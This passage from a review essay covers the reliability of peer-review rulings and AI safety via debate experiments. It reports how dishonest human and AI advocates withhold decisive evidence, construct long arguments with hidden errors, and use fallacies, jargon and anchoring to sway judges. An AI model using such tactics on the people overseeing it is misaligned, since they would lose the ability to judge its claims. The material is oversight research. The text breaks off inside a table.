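Grok 4.5 also checked the claims about 101 of the papers. Of 5,527 concrete claims, meaning those that can be settled from the paper alone, it marked 18.2% as refuted. To refute a claim, the model had to quote at least eight consecutive words of the paper, and a program confirmed that the quotation was genuine. The model upheld 34.1% of the claims, and the rest were only partly answered or impossible to decide. The share of valid claims is probably higher than 34.1%, because the model could uphold only claims that something was missing.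 It could not uphold a correct claim that a step in a proof was faulty, for example.

The refuted share, 18.2%, is uncertain and could be too high, because Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers. If a reviewer rightly complained about a missing experiment and the authors then added it, the final version appears to refute the complaint. About 89% of the refuted claims allege that something is missing, which is the kind of claim most exposed to this problem. If all of those were true of the submitted manuscripts, the remaining refutations would be less than 2% of the claims checked, which is hard to believe given how often reviewers overlook things. The *ReviewScore* figure for stated weaknesses, 15.2%, is also close to Liu's.

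The AI checker also adds some uncertainty. It gave the right verdict in 48 of 50 test cases, but these were fairly easy. Liu and colleagues took sentences from a paper, turned each into a claim that the paper omitted that point, and asked the model to check the claim against the same paper or an unrelated one.

What happened next to an issue depended heavily on how many reviewers in the committee had raised it:

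| Reviewers who raised the issue | Issues | Share that reached the chair's note |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7,607 | 5.7% |
| Two | 783 | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 416 | 56.5% |

Liu and colleagues detected no effect of an issue's correctness on whether it reached the note. Among issues raised by one reviewer, about 5% of those upheld and about 5% of those refuted reached the note. Among issues raised by several reviewers, the shares ranged from 30% to 41%, with overlapping margins of error. If reaching the note counts as acceptance, the true and false acceptance rates for issues raised by one reviewer are both about 5%, and Youden's index is close to zero.

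That condition may not hold, because a note is only a partial record of what the chair believed. Reviewers raised about 18 issues per committee and the average note contained four claims, so chairs had to leave out most of the issues. Many of those were presumably true but unimportant. Chairs may also have checked false objections, dismissed them and seen no need to mention them, but then false objections should have appeared in the notes less often than true ones.

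Using final manuscripts could also have hidden a real difference. If a chair recognised a valid objection and put it in the note, and the authors fixed the problem before publication, the checker would record the chair as having passed on a refuted claim. The sample also lacks the papers that both committees rejected, where decisive objections were probably most common and chairs may have separated true objections from false ones more successfully.

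The claims that chairs added were no more reliable than those from reviewers. Nearly half of the claims in the notes matched nothing in the reviews that the chair had read. The model refuted 23% of the added claims that it could judge, compared with 16% of the claims that came from a review, a difference within the margin of error.

### How chairs weigh a dispute

Chairs' descriptions of their work make these results less surprising. For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people who had served as area chairs for ICLR. When reviewers disagreed, 18 chairs gave more weight to long, detailed reviews with concrete evidence, from reviewers who took part in the discussion. Five relied on the reviewers whose expertise best matched the paper, and three used the authors' replies to assess the reviews.

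These habits are sensible for a busy chair, but most of them are ways of judging the reviewer instead of the objection. The length of a review, for example, doesn't show whether its objection is correct. The authors' reply is more relevant, since it may point to the page that settles the matter, but it comes from an interested party. One chair said that authors are polite to reviewers and then write to the chair to discredit them.

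The chairs also disagreed about whether they should examine the paper themselves. Fourteen took a hands-on approach and tended to review papers and argue for promising ones. Others were reluctant to read submissions or offer an opinion, and based their decisions on the reviewers' consensus and the arguments they found most convincing. Five worried about whether they were entitled to overrule reviewers. One said, "There are times when I think all the reviewers are wrong", but was unsure whether acting on this was part of the job.

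Some chairs reported spending about ten minutes on a paper, and others between 45 minutes and several hours. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study took about seven minutes per criticism. At that pace, a chair would need about two hours to check the 18 issues that a committee typically raises. A chair who spends ten minutes has about half a minute for each issue, which is enough time to see how many reviewers raised it but not to find out whether they are right.

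Reviewers could do some of the checking, but 22 of the 27 chairs reported that reviewers often stopped participating after submitting their reviews. Many left their opinions unchanged after the authors' reply or never responded to it.

The interviews took place in August and September 2023, so practices may have changed since. The 27 interviewees were volunteers from the 540 former chairs whom Arous and colleagues emailed, and people who agree to be interviewed about peer review may well take more care over it than their colleagues do.

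### The chair's summary as arbiter

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, assumes that chairs have already decided which disputed review comments are wrong. It draws on 3,900 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. When a paper's authors say that a reviewer is mistaken, an AI model reads the chair's summary and decides which side it supports. If it supports the authors, the benchmark marks the reviewer's comment as incorrect and drops it from the reference answers. Deng and colleagues found at least one such comment in 76% of papers.

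The method works only if the summary addresses the disputed point and the chair is right about it. Both conditions are doubtful.

An AI judge rated how well the summaries covered the main disputes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.58 for papers with up to four comments marked as incorrect and 2.85 for papers with more. This is consistent with the four claims per note that Liu and colleagues counted. When a summary doesn't mention a dispute, the model has little to use except the summary's overall tone.

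Deng and colleagues had doctoral students in machine learning check the labels for a sample of 50 papers. The labels for disputes between reviewers and authors were 66.8% accurate when measured against the students' judgments. Accuracy was 79.8% for accepted papers and 50.0% for rejected ones, which is chance level for a question with two answers. Deng and colleagues explain that the students tended to side with the reviewer when a summary was negative and gave no details about the point in dispute.

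Treating the tone of a chair's summary as a ruling on each objection is risky, even where the students and the model agree. In the 2021 experiment, the second committee rejected half of the papers that the first had accepted. The same complaint about one of those papers could count as incorrect under the first chair's favourable summary and correct under the second chair's unfavourable one.

The students' check apparently tested how well the model had read the discussion, so it does not establish that the chairs were right. The only evidence on whether they were right is the comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which correct issues were no more likely than incorrect ones to reach the note. Deng and colleagues also reason that when two parties conflict, at least one of them must be wrong. That is true of a dispute about whether a table is missing, but not of one about whether three datasets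 are enough.

Deng and colleagues call the summary a coarse signal but argue that it is more trustworthy than an AI model's own opinion or unfiltered reviews. It may be good enough for removing some bad comments from a large collection, at least for accepted papers, but not for use as an answer key to measure how accurately anyone judges objections, because the key would contain the errors that the measurement is meant to find.

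### Majorities and shared mistakes

Committees ought to have an advantage over a single judge, because one member's slip can be outvoted by the others. The Marquis de Condorcet gave this idea a mathematical form in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem. If each judge is right with probability *p* and the judges err independently, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

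*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p* = 0.7, the probability that a majority is right is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. A majority of five such judges is right 84% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. When judges are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. With *p* = 0.4, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

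The same formula applies separately to the true and false acceptance rates. If three independent judges each uphold 85% of valid objections and 20% of invalid ones, the majority will uphold 94% and 10%, which raises Youden's index from 0.65 to 0.84. But if each judge upholds an especially plausible kind of invalid objection 60% of the time, the majority will uphold it 65% of the time, so the committee does worse than its members on the objections that are hardest to judge.

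A majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge when the judges all make the same errors. If three judges are right about the same 70% of disputes, they always vote the same way, so the majority is also right 70% of the time.

In a less extreme case, each judge has an 85% chance of being right on four fifths of disputes and a 10% chance on the remaining fifth, which again makes 70% overall. A majority of three is right about 76% of the time. It does better than a single judge on the ordinary disputes but worse on the misleading ones, where accuracy falls from 10% to 3%.

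*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well small language models could judge whether answers to test questions were correct when given the reference answers. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time, and majority votes among three of the top models added only 0.06 percentage points. If the models had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 97% of the time, so their mistakes must have overlapped almost entirely. Some of this apparent overlap may have come from faults in the program that scored the verdicts. No comparable figures exist for human judges ruling on objections to papers.

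Liu and colleagues offer an indirect test of whether human reviewers make independent mistakes. If they mostly do, a claim raised by both committees should be right more often than a claim raised by only one. The rates at which the two kinds of claim were upheld and refuted differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. Perhaps reviewers tend to misread the same badly written passages. The final manuscripts may again be part of the explanation, since authors have more reason to fix a problem that both committees mention, and the fix then makes the claim look false.

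The theorem also makes a more basic assumption, that every judge considers the same question. On a review committee, most issues come from only one reviewer, and the other two or three have usually expressed no view. They may not have noticed the point, or may have agreed and thought it too small to mention. A chair who counts reviewers as though they had voted will treat their silence as opposition, and a valid objection that took unusual expertise to find will look like a minority opinion. To get the benefit of a majority, the chair would have to ask each of the other reviewers to check the objection.

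### What discussion adds

Such checking usually happens during discussion, but discussion can also destroy the independence that a majority's advantage depends on. Sixteen of the chairs Arous and colleagues interviewed tried to bring about consensus by encouraging reviewers with divergent views or weak arguments to read the other reviews. A reviewer who then changes position may have found a mistake or may be giving in to the others.

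Huang cites an earlier study of ICLR in which disagreement among reviewers fell by roughly 9% to 10% after the authors replied. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 for the initial reviews to 0.586 for the final ones. If reviewers were converging on the truth, separate committees should also move closer to each other. The conferences differ and scores are not rulings on objections, but the comparison suggests that reviewers can come to agree with their own committee without agreeing more with other committees.

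A study of AI safety research gives a more favourable picture of discussion, with some qualifications. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers to score 135 AI-written research proposals. Four researchers rated each group of three proposals independently, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured whether a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair. This is a good design because giving way to one's partner would not by itself raise agreement with the other pair.

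Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After discussion, agreement among those who reported strong confidence was 68%. This improvement combines the effect of talking with the effect of selecting the confident judgments:

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
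| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgments, agreement fell slightly after discussion. It rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and that rise could be due to chance because the group contains just 65 comparisons after discussion. Baig and colleagues also averaged the two partners' earlier scores, which gave 57%. This is some evidence that the conversations did more than smooth out random variation. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgments deserved confidence.

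The benchmark's headline figure, an estimated 77% agreement, is based on 92 pairs of proposals chosen by further selection. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. For many of these pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that could be compared directly, agreement was 83%.

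These figures concern preferences between proposals, which have no answer key, so they cannot show how often rulings on objections are correct. The recorded conversations are better evidence of how discussion might help with a disputed criticism. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct either mistake by pointing to a passage or a paper. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. In one such case, one researcher preferred a proposal as a simple first step and the other found it unoriginal. After discussing it, they understood each other's reasons but left their rankings essentially unchanged.

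## Nonexperts choosing between two advocates

Sometimes the person deciding a dispute cannot understand the work in question. An editor may have no referee left who knows the method, or a dean may have to settle a quarrel between two statisticians. A judge who cannot check the objection can still let the critic and the author challenge each other's claims and see which ones hold up.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a procedure for training AI systems. Two advocates each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one advocate can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The procedure assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say this has to be tested in each setting.

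"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The judge never compares everything about the two places, because skilled advocates argue only about the point that decides the choice.

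In theory, this lets a weak judge settle very hard questions. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two figures is false, and Bob picks a false one. They split that half of the range in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

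Irving and colleagues describe the general case with a judge *H* who can do only short calculations. If one advocate presents evidence *x* about a question *q*, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) is true?", a class called NP. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the question becomes whether there is an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true for every *y*. Each further round adds another such condition. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, a debate between perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

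The theorem assumes perfect play, a judge who never makes a mistake on the last step, and advocates who cannot fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden.

### One question, judged both ways

Researchers test whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an answer that is right half the time. The judge may question the consultant but hears from nobody else. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the same question under both procedures in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and published the transcripts.

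The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the science-fiction story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to two Cubans. Advocate A defended the correct answer, that Pashkov wants scapegoats for his own plans. Advocate B argued that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Both advocates could read the story, but the judge saw only their statements and the passages they quoted, which the software highlighted to show that they were genuine.

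The judge initially gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct. In the opening statements, A quoted a report of the Cubans' arrest, in which they complain that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B, partly from missing the mention of arms in A's quotation. The judge also asked A to show that the fat little Russian was Pashkov.

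A pointed out the oversight and quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. B relied on the Cold War alliance between Russia and Cuba and did not explain the arrest. The judge moved to 60% for A and asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans.

In the third round, A quoted a sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and said this happened after the conversation B was relying on. B quoted more of that conversation, including the part where Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge chose A with 99% confidence, noting that A's evidence came later in the story and that B had contested none of it.

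In the consultancy, another judge heard from only one advocate, the consultant, who argued for the wrong answer in eleven statements. The judge sensibly asked what a dishonest advocate would quote in support of the other answer. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but left out both their complaint about being framed and the invoice in the stolen car. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which did not help, and eventually chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence while suspecting that the consultant was hiding something.

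Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they are not a representative sample, but they show what an opponent can add. Both judges asked for the evidence on the other side, but only the debate included someone with a reason to supply it.

### Experiments with stories

Four experiments with human judges used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the experimenters kept only the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.

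In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story, using at most 500 characters and up to three supporting passages. The 194 judges, recruited online, could see the whole story for only 90 seconds. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong answers were most consistently tempting, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the selected passages, and 71.7% when they had both the passages and the arguments. On the remaining questions, judges with the passages were also more accurate without the arguments.

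One possible reason is that the writers never answered each other. A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of rebuttals. The experimenters chose the 16 best of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, again with the story available. Judges with the story and the selected passages chose correctly 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The remaining responses were wrong answers or abstentions. These differences could be due to chance. When the experimenters rewarded abstention more strongly, accuracy on the questions judges answered was almost the same in all three conditions.

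Michael and colleagues then hid the whole story from the judges. Their 19 participants, mostly university debaters, served as both advocates and judges. An advocate could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. The judge decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

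The overall consultancy figure overstates how accurate judges were when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. These consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time, which is the false acceptance rate. When cases are split evenly between the two answers, Youden's index equals twice the accuracy minus one, which gives about 0.68 for debate and 0.48 for consultancy.

Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Judges earned points for assigning a high probability to the right answer and lost a little for each extra round. On average, judges in consultancies scored lower than they would have by answering "50%" immediately.

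In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human advocates with AI models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. The advocate wrote 16 drafts of each statement, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The 21 human judges, again without access to the story, were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, though on a separate batch of questions.

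Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept those who agreed with the others and explained their decisions well. They avoided selecting judges for accuracy, but a randomly chosen editor might still do worse. Judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. In debates where the judge could not intervene, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of cases, and they were right in 94% of those.

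### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran had little reason to favour either side beforehand. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each side a 45% to 55% chance of being right. By contrast, a person who rules on a scientific dispute may already favour one side.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested nonexpert judges on 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. The AI advocates, both versions of GPT-4o, could cite reference sources, but the judges had to rely on what the advocates reported. Each judge gave an answer before and after three rounds of debate.

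Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 sessions. Across the same number of consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference was largest among mainstream judges, whose accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with a consultant. Sceptics improved with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with a consultant, and the difference between the two final figures could be due to chance.

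One adviser did not help because judges often agreed with the consultant even when the consultant was wrong. In the published breakdown, judges ended up agreeing in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant was right and about 63% of those in which the consultant was wrong. Youden's index, the difference between these two rates, was therefore only about 0.21. Among judges who started with the right answer and had a mistaken consultant, only 49% kept that answer (40% among mainstream judges).

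Carro, Mester and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 507 participants, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it concerned exploratory research.

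Each participant took part in only one session. Roughly half began with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The advocates were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each made three statements of up to 100 words, and neither had a hidden document to quote.

The results for individual judges were:

| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
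|---|---|---|
| Debate on the question asked | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). For the second row, Carro and colleagues asked participants about a different statement on the same subject to see whether a corrected belief carried over. Final accuracy was nearly the same as in the first row, which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

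The 16-point gain is good evidence that debate moved judges towards the truth, but not that it made them reliable. These judges began below 50%, so the debates mostly undid a disadvantage. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates on the question asked, and with that number a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Debate judges finished about nine points ahead of consultancy judges, but the two groups started at different levels of accuracy, and a gap that large could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

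This table lists the experiments together. In the last two rows, the column for no advocates gives judges' answers before the session, and the two figures come from different groups or sessions.

| Experiment | Judges | Evidence the judge could see | No advocates | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 | Whole story for 90 seconds, selected passages | 73.3%* | – | 71.7%* |
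| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 | Whole story for up to five minutes, selected passages | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | Quoted passages only | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Quoted passages only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | What advocates cited from sources | 61–63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 in all | Advocates' statements only | 41–51% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

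*On about half of the questions.

### Panels of people and panels of models

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one, and their findings about people differ from those about AI models.

With people, they reanalysed the answers of participants who had read debates by combining them into groups. The percentages imply 72 groups, apparently of about three people each. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after. Both improvements were statistically significant.

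Most of that improvement came from the debate. Individuals in the same pool were right about 47% of the time before the debate and 61% after it, so weighted voting added only about four points to the final figure. Weighted voting showed a larger gain than individuals did partly because it started lower, as the jury theorem predicts when judges are wrong more often than right. Khan and colleagues found a bigger benefit from pooling: combining several judges' answers to the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Their judges were much more accurate to begin with, which makes a majority more likely to be right.

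Discussion did not improve accuracy the way voting did. When groups of two to four discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, each participant discussed the question with two AI models that argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

The remaining findings about panels come from AI judges, most of which had been instructed to hold a true or false belief:

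- Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they deliberated, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve.
- Requiring three copies of a model to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.
- Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.
- In panels of three copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, 25.8% of the time against 17.7%.

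Carro and colleagues suggest, based on the last finding, that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones. But the pattern reversed when the panel contained different models, and the evidence for three-judge panels is weak after accounting for the judges' confidence. Citing the pattern as a finding about human committees would be a mistake.

Debate had mixed effects on single AI judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that decline could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be misled by it.

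### Why the results differ

Results were best in the experiments that hid the story from judges and worst in those that let judges read it. Michael and colleagues give three reasons why their results differed from those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debates had no fixed length, so an advocate always had to expect a reply. Judges could also ask questions, and they had to depend on the advocates because they could not skim the story.

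Khan and colleagues' later results count against the first two explanations. Their debates had a fixed length of three rounds, and human judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than those who could not, yet accuracy was still 88%. The hidden story is therefore the most likely explanation. A judge who can search the text for 90 seconds is already right about 70% of the time, and a stranger's argument may help less than another half-minute of reading. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey after the one-round experiment, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them because they were too misleading.

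Verified quotation matters at least as much. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. AI judges became less accurate when the researchers removed the quotations, because an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story. They became more accurate when the researchers removed the arguments and kept the quotations. The selected passages were also the useful part for Parrish's human judges.

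But quotations from one side are not enough. The human consultants in Michael's experiment quoted more text per round than the two debaters combined, yet their judges did worse than the judges of debates. In a debate, an opponent can quote the passage that the other side would rather omit, as happened with the invoice. In 52% of the consultancies that Michael's judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the figure was 74%.

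When advocates have no text to quote, the judge has to decide which of them to believe. This may be why the gains were smaller for COVID-19 claims, where advocates could cite sources but the judge could not easily confirm what the sources said. It may also be why accuracy stayed low in Carro's experiment. The experiments also differed in their subject matter and judges, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of quotation.

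The advocates' skill has opposite effects in the two procedures. When Michael and colleagues replaced human advocates with GPT-4, accuracy fell from 84% to 78% in debate but rose from 74% to 80% in consultancy. Neither change was statistically clear, but Khan and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale with AI judges, which became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies as the advocates became more persuasive. In the GPT-4 consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because a clumsy lie is easier to recognise than an honest but uninspired case.

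Judges' mistakes in debates were often the honest advocate's fault. In 67% of the wrong decisions that Khan and colleagues examined, the advocate for the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of the mistakes in their experiment to an honest advocate who failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of that experiment's mistakes, the judge also contributed by ending the debate after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

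These results all come from advocates of similar ability. The AI debaters were copies of the same model, and the human debaters came from a small, mostly experienced group. In an actual dispute, the critic may write much better than the author, or the reverse. Judges seem to decide more accurately when both advocates are more skilled, but presumably not when only the one who is wrong is more skilled.

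### From stories to methods and proofs

Some technical disputes closely resemble the story questions. If a reviewer wrongly says that a paper omits a baseline, the author can quote the comparison from the appendix, and a judge who knows little about the method can see that it exists. Most of the false claims that Liu and colleagues identified in conference reviews were of this kind. A true claim that something is missing is harder to demonstrate, since no quotation can prove an absence, but if the author keeps failing to produce the passage, the judge has good reason to believe the reviewer.

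The judge still has to understand the evidence. In Khan's experiment, the advocates and the judge differed only in access to the story, and the right sentence was one that anyone could understand. But an editor who finds the right table in an appendix may not know whether it shows the baseline that the reviewer meant. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to advocates who reason better than the judge, or to questions that draw on a large body of evidence.

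In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the advocates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, which was enough because a few sentences could usually settle the matter. Disputes about methods often have no such decisive passage. Judging whether a statistical test suits a data set takes general knowledge and experience with similar data. Michael and colleagues warn that some of what experts know may be trained intuition, which they cannot easily put into words, let alone quote.

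Each quiz question also has one official answer that is supposed to be right. Michael and colleagues asked their advocates afterwards whether that answer was correct, and in about 13% of cases the advocates called it arguable or wrong, even though several readers had already checked the questions, which were about short stories. When the dispute is over a criticism of a research paper, both sides may be partly right, or they may disagree about how much the flaw matters. In those cases, a judge who must pick a winner is deciding something other than whether the criticism is accurate.

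Proofs look better suited to debate, since the critic can ask the author to break the argument into smaller steps until they disagree about just one. The prime-counting example works this way, but it assumes that the honest side can always tell which part is wrong.

Michael and colleagues describe some early experiments by Barnes and Christiano, on counterintuitive physics problems, in which that assumption failed. A dishonest advocate could build a long, many-step argument. Both sides knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could say with confidence which step was wrong. Such an argument may look to a judge just like a long, correct one. Michael and colleagues did not see much of this with stories, where an honest advocate could point to a sentence.

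A related weakness in the original theory is that the honest side might need to simulate a computation with exponentially many steps to win, which no real advocate could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed procedures in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. This removes a theoretical obstacle, but the results are about idealised advocates, and no experiment described here has tested people on a disputed research proof.

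Narrowing a dispute, even to one step, helps only if it ends with something the judge can check. Most of the mathematicians in Inglis's study who had accepted the calculus proof were not persuaded by the objection to it. The two sides in the abc conjecture dispute have long known roughly where they disagree, but they still have not settled it.

Another gap in the evidence concerns judges' biases. Michael and colleagues note that their judges had no strong views to begin with. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases (2026)* examines how advocates' style affects judges when the facts stay the same.

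### Scientific evidence in court

Courts in countries such as the United States and Britain have relied on opposing advocates for centuries. In principle, each side's lawyer looks for the best evidence for that side, so the court is less likely to miss something important than if it relied on one investigator who had formed an early opinion. The second advocate had the same advantage in the debate about Pashkov.

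Michael and colleagues also summarise several weaknesses that the legal literature describes and the experiments mostly exclude. Marvin Frankel complained in 1977 that verdicts depend on the lawyers' relative skill and their stock of tricks. Keith Findley (2011) noted that in American criminal cases the prosecution has more money and better access to forensic laboratories and the crime scene. He also noted that lawyers can withhold evidence until the trial, so that the other side has no time to prepare. Jerome Frank argued in 1949 that hostile questioning can distort what witnesses say.

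Some of these problems also arise in technical disputes. A large laboratory can spend weeks answering a critic who works alone, and an author may hold the raw data that would show who is right. Two copies of an AI model with the same documents would avoid both inequalities. The main legal alternative to opposing advocates is an inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate gathers the evidence. In a technical dispute, the magistrate would also have to understand the work, and people usually turn to advocates because they can't find someone who is both neutral and able to do so.

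Trial judges in the United States also have to assess science themselves, because they decide whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations of psychological science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave judges descriptions of an expert's research that varied in whether the study was well designed and whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it.

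Seventeen per cent of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the quality of the study nor whether it had been published made a difference. If admitting the evidence counts as accepting that the study is sound, the true and false acceptance rates were about equal, so Youden's index was close to zero.

Compared with untrained judges, judges with scientific training rated valid evidence more highly and gave lower ratings to a study with a confound, meaning that the groups it compared differed in some other way that could explain the result. A judge who does not know why a confound matters may also underrate an opposing expert's objection to it, so the expert would need to explain the principle as well as point out the flaw.

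## Why wrong arguments convince judges

A judge who has heard both sides can still choose the wrong one. Sometimes the judge lacks knowledge, like the trial judges who did not know why a confound matters. Sometimes a false claim wins because its advocate presents it well, or because someone has shaped it to pass the checks judges usually make. An argument can also be so long that nobody can find the mistake in it.

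### Rhetoric in detective stories

Gefei Liu and colleagues measured the effect of presentation by changing how one side argued while keeping the facts of the case the same. Their paper, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, uses four short mysteries with known solutions. In each debate, one AI advocate accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had thought that person guilty. Each advocate laid out favourable facts, made its accusation, then rebutted the other side. Neither was allowed to invent evidence.

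Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions, which makes 68 debates in all. In an altered version, an AI model rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four devices:

- **Anchoring:** the advocate kept tying the argument back to the facts in the opening statement.
- **Fallacies:** the advocate relied on bad logic, such as insisting that a witness was either right about everything or had made up the whole story.
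- **Jargon:** the advocate used legal or forensic terms that added no information.
- **Added length:** the advocate used more words and gave one more supporting reason.

The 369 judges, recruited online, each read one debate without seeing the story and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. They earned an extra 50 cents for a right answer. The rhetorical devices were on the true side in half of the altered debates and on the false side in the other half, so the experiment could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

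The altered side won about 59% of the time. Gefei Liu and colleagues estimate that the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points (p = 0.002). They had registered this prediction before collecting the data. The estimates for single devices are much less certain:

| Device | Shift towards the altered side | 95% confidence interval |
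|---|---|---|
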